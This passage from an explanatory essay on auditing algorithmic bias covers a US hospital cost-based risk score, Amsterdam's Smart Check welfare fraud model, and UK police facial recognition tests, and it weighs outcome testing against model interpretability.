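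The score predicted cost well for both racial groups. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the hospital's threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* explains that Black patients had long had worse access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the program treated low spending as a sign of low need. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that without the bias, the Black share of the patients selected for extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

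No test against the program's own label could have revealed this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has good access to care and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has poor access and costs $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost gives them different scores, and its errors are

$10,000 − $10,000 = 0 and $7,000 − $7,000 = 0

Splitting the test by race would not help, because the error is zero in both groups. The pneumonia data had a similar flaw, because its label recorded which patients survived after treatment, not which would have been at risk without it.

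To find the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the hospital's risk scores with a second measure of patients' need. The scores were linked to medical records, so the researchers could count each patient's chronic conditions. They also knew that the program had been trained to predict cost, which was a better clue than its weights. They did not need to read the weights, and doing so might not have helped, because a model that predicts higher costs for sicker patients looks sensible.

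The findings came from one hospital, and Obermeyer and colleagues warned that they might not apply elsewhere. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the pattern. It worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which greatly reduced the bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam repeatedly tested its model, Smart Check, for bias, and gave journalists several versions of it along with the code and internal documents.

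Amsterdam meant Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of GAM like the later pneumonia model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says the city chose it because the program makes clear which data led it to flag an application.

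The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

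| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against people without Dutch nationality. The fourth suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second, known as the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Equalising it does not equalise the fourth measure, since

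share of flags that are wrong = share of applicants wrongly flagged / share of applicants flagged

If the model wrongly flags 15% of each group but flags 35% of one and 50% of the other in total, then 43% of the flags are wrong in the first group and 30% in the second.

In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had staff check the results, with no consequences for applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers' decisions in the same way and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

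To correct the model's bias, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigating. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and needing investigation, and the retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. The city did not try to correct other gaps. Before the pilot, it stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

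In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

Part of this reversal could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the chance would be about one in 30. The city calls the bias analysis inconclusive in its own account on openresearch.amsterdam.

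The city and Lighthouse Reports disagree about how well the model worked. The city reported that it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. Both say the city ended the project in November 2023 because it could not be certain that the model did not discriminate.

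Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training examples were cases that needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why its bias changed direction. Being able to read the model did not settle the question, because nationality was not one of its 15 features and so had no curve. Any effect on Dutch or foreign applicants came from how those features were distributed among them, which can change from one year's applicants to the next.

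The journalists also found that parents were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the reweighting had widened this gap. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports therefore designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight groupings, including gender, citizenship and parenthood. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against women with a migration background. The journalists could not check this because the totals covered only one characteristic at a time.

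### Face searches by the UK police

The obstacle in a British case was the secrecy of the test results. UK police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, and it holds some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits an image, such as one from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces. A threshold can exclude faces that are not similar enough.

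The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the Home Office and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. In one set of 3,513 searches, the database also contained another photograph of the volunteer being searched for, and the software ranked that photograph first in all but three. On this result alone, the software appeared to work almost perfectly for every group.

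The bias appeared in a second set of searches for volunteers who were not in the database, where any face above the threshold was a false match:

| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
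| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

According to news reports, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for White women at 0.80 was 0.1%, or about one false match in roughly 800 searches. The gap itself is well established, since the true rate for Black women is probably between about 5% and 15%, even allowing for the small number of volunteers.

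A strict threshold removes the false matches but creates a different inequality. At 0.90, the software found the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers.

A false match puts people already in the database at risk, because they could become suspects. How often each group is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the top false matches if police searched for all six groups equally often, but 9% if searches followed arrest figures.

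Internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The chiefs raised the match threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not heard of the bias until late November 2025.

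The Home Office and the police would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they were using. But the Home Office has said that the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

The Home Office also reported that it had bought replacement software that police can use at settings with "no significant demographic variation", which can still include some variation. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, but the laboratory judged the differences too small to be statistically significant.

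The test measured the software, mostly with good photographs, but not the officers who review its matches. The Home Office relies on those officers as a safeguard. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how they work. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Inspectors also found that officers had submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

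### The case for testing outcomes without understanding the model

Like Weller, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that understanding a model is mostly a means to some other end. If that end is avoiding discrimination, auditors can directly measure how the model treats different people.

These audits give her considerable support. Outsiders found large biases in the face classifiers and the police software without needing to look inside them, and the companies reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women while researchers were still arguing about the cause. Although Amsterdam chose a model that people could read, the bias against foreign applicants showed up in its error rates, which later led the city to stop. Similarly, doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked.

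Outcome tests can also be applied equally to people. Amsterdam could not directly inspect how its caseworkers made decisions, but it could count their mistakes and compare them with the model's. The city's own figures had shown that the process it returned to after abandoning Smart Check was biased, which an explanation of the model would not have revealed. An error rate of 34.7% is also hard to misunderstand, whereas explanations can be false and data scientists often misread them.

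An error rate is only as useful as the choices behind it, including which groups to compare. Amsterdam did not choose parents as a group to compare, so its tests could not find the bias against them. Software such as the unfairness tree can search through many groups, but only those that the records describe. People affected by a system can suggest other groups, as ordinary users have done elsewhere. A council that included welfare recipients objected to Smart Check's use of age, and the city removed that variable.

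The test also needs reliable labels. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* draws this point from Obermeyer and colleagues, who showed that data can be a source of bias. Smart Check had the same weakness, because its labels came from earlier investigations and the city admitted that they were open to interpretation. If investigators had been harsher on one group, the model could have reproduced their bias and still scored well.

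Finally, the data must come from actual use. Smart Check looked fair on past applications but unfair on new ones. A pilot can supply better data, but only by exposing people to the system, and Amsterdam's exposed nearly 1,600 applicants. By contrast, the researchers who read the asthma rule recognised the danger before the model had sent any patient home.

Outcome testing is better when auditors compare more groups, question their labels and run careful pilots, and reading the model is no substitute for these steps. A reader of the health-care score would probably have missed its bias, and Smart Check's curves did not show an effect on nationality. But these steps do not help with a bias that nobody has thought of, because a table of error rates covers only the groups that the auditors chose. Someone who reads a model's curves may come across such a bias by accident. A table of error rates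 also does not give a rejected applicant the reasons that European law may require.

### Causes and untested groups

Measuring a bias does not explain it, and the explanation matters for repairing it. Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the program predicted, so they could trace the racial gap to the choice of label and knew what to change. Amsterdam did not know what caused the bias in its system. It adjusted the training data until the bias disappeared on past applications, but could not tell whether the correction would last.

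The same audit can also leave many other biases untested. The National Physical Laboratory compared sexes, age groups and three ethnic groups, but published no separate results for its 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. It also did not compare other groups, for example people with and without facial scars. The software could therefore confuse scarred faces far more often than others even if every figure in the laboratory's tables is correct.
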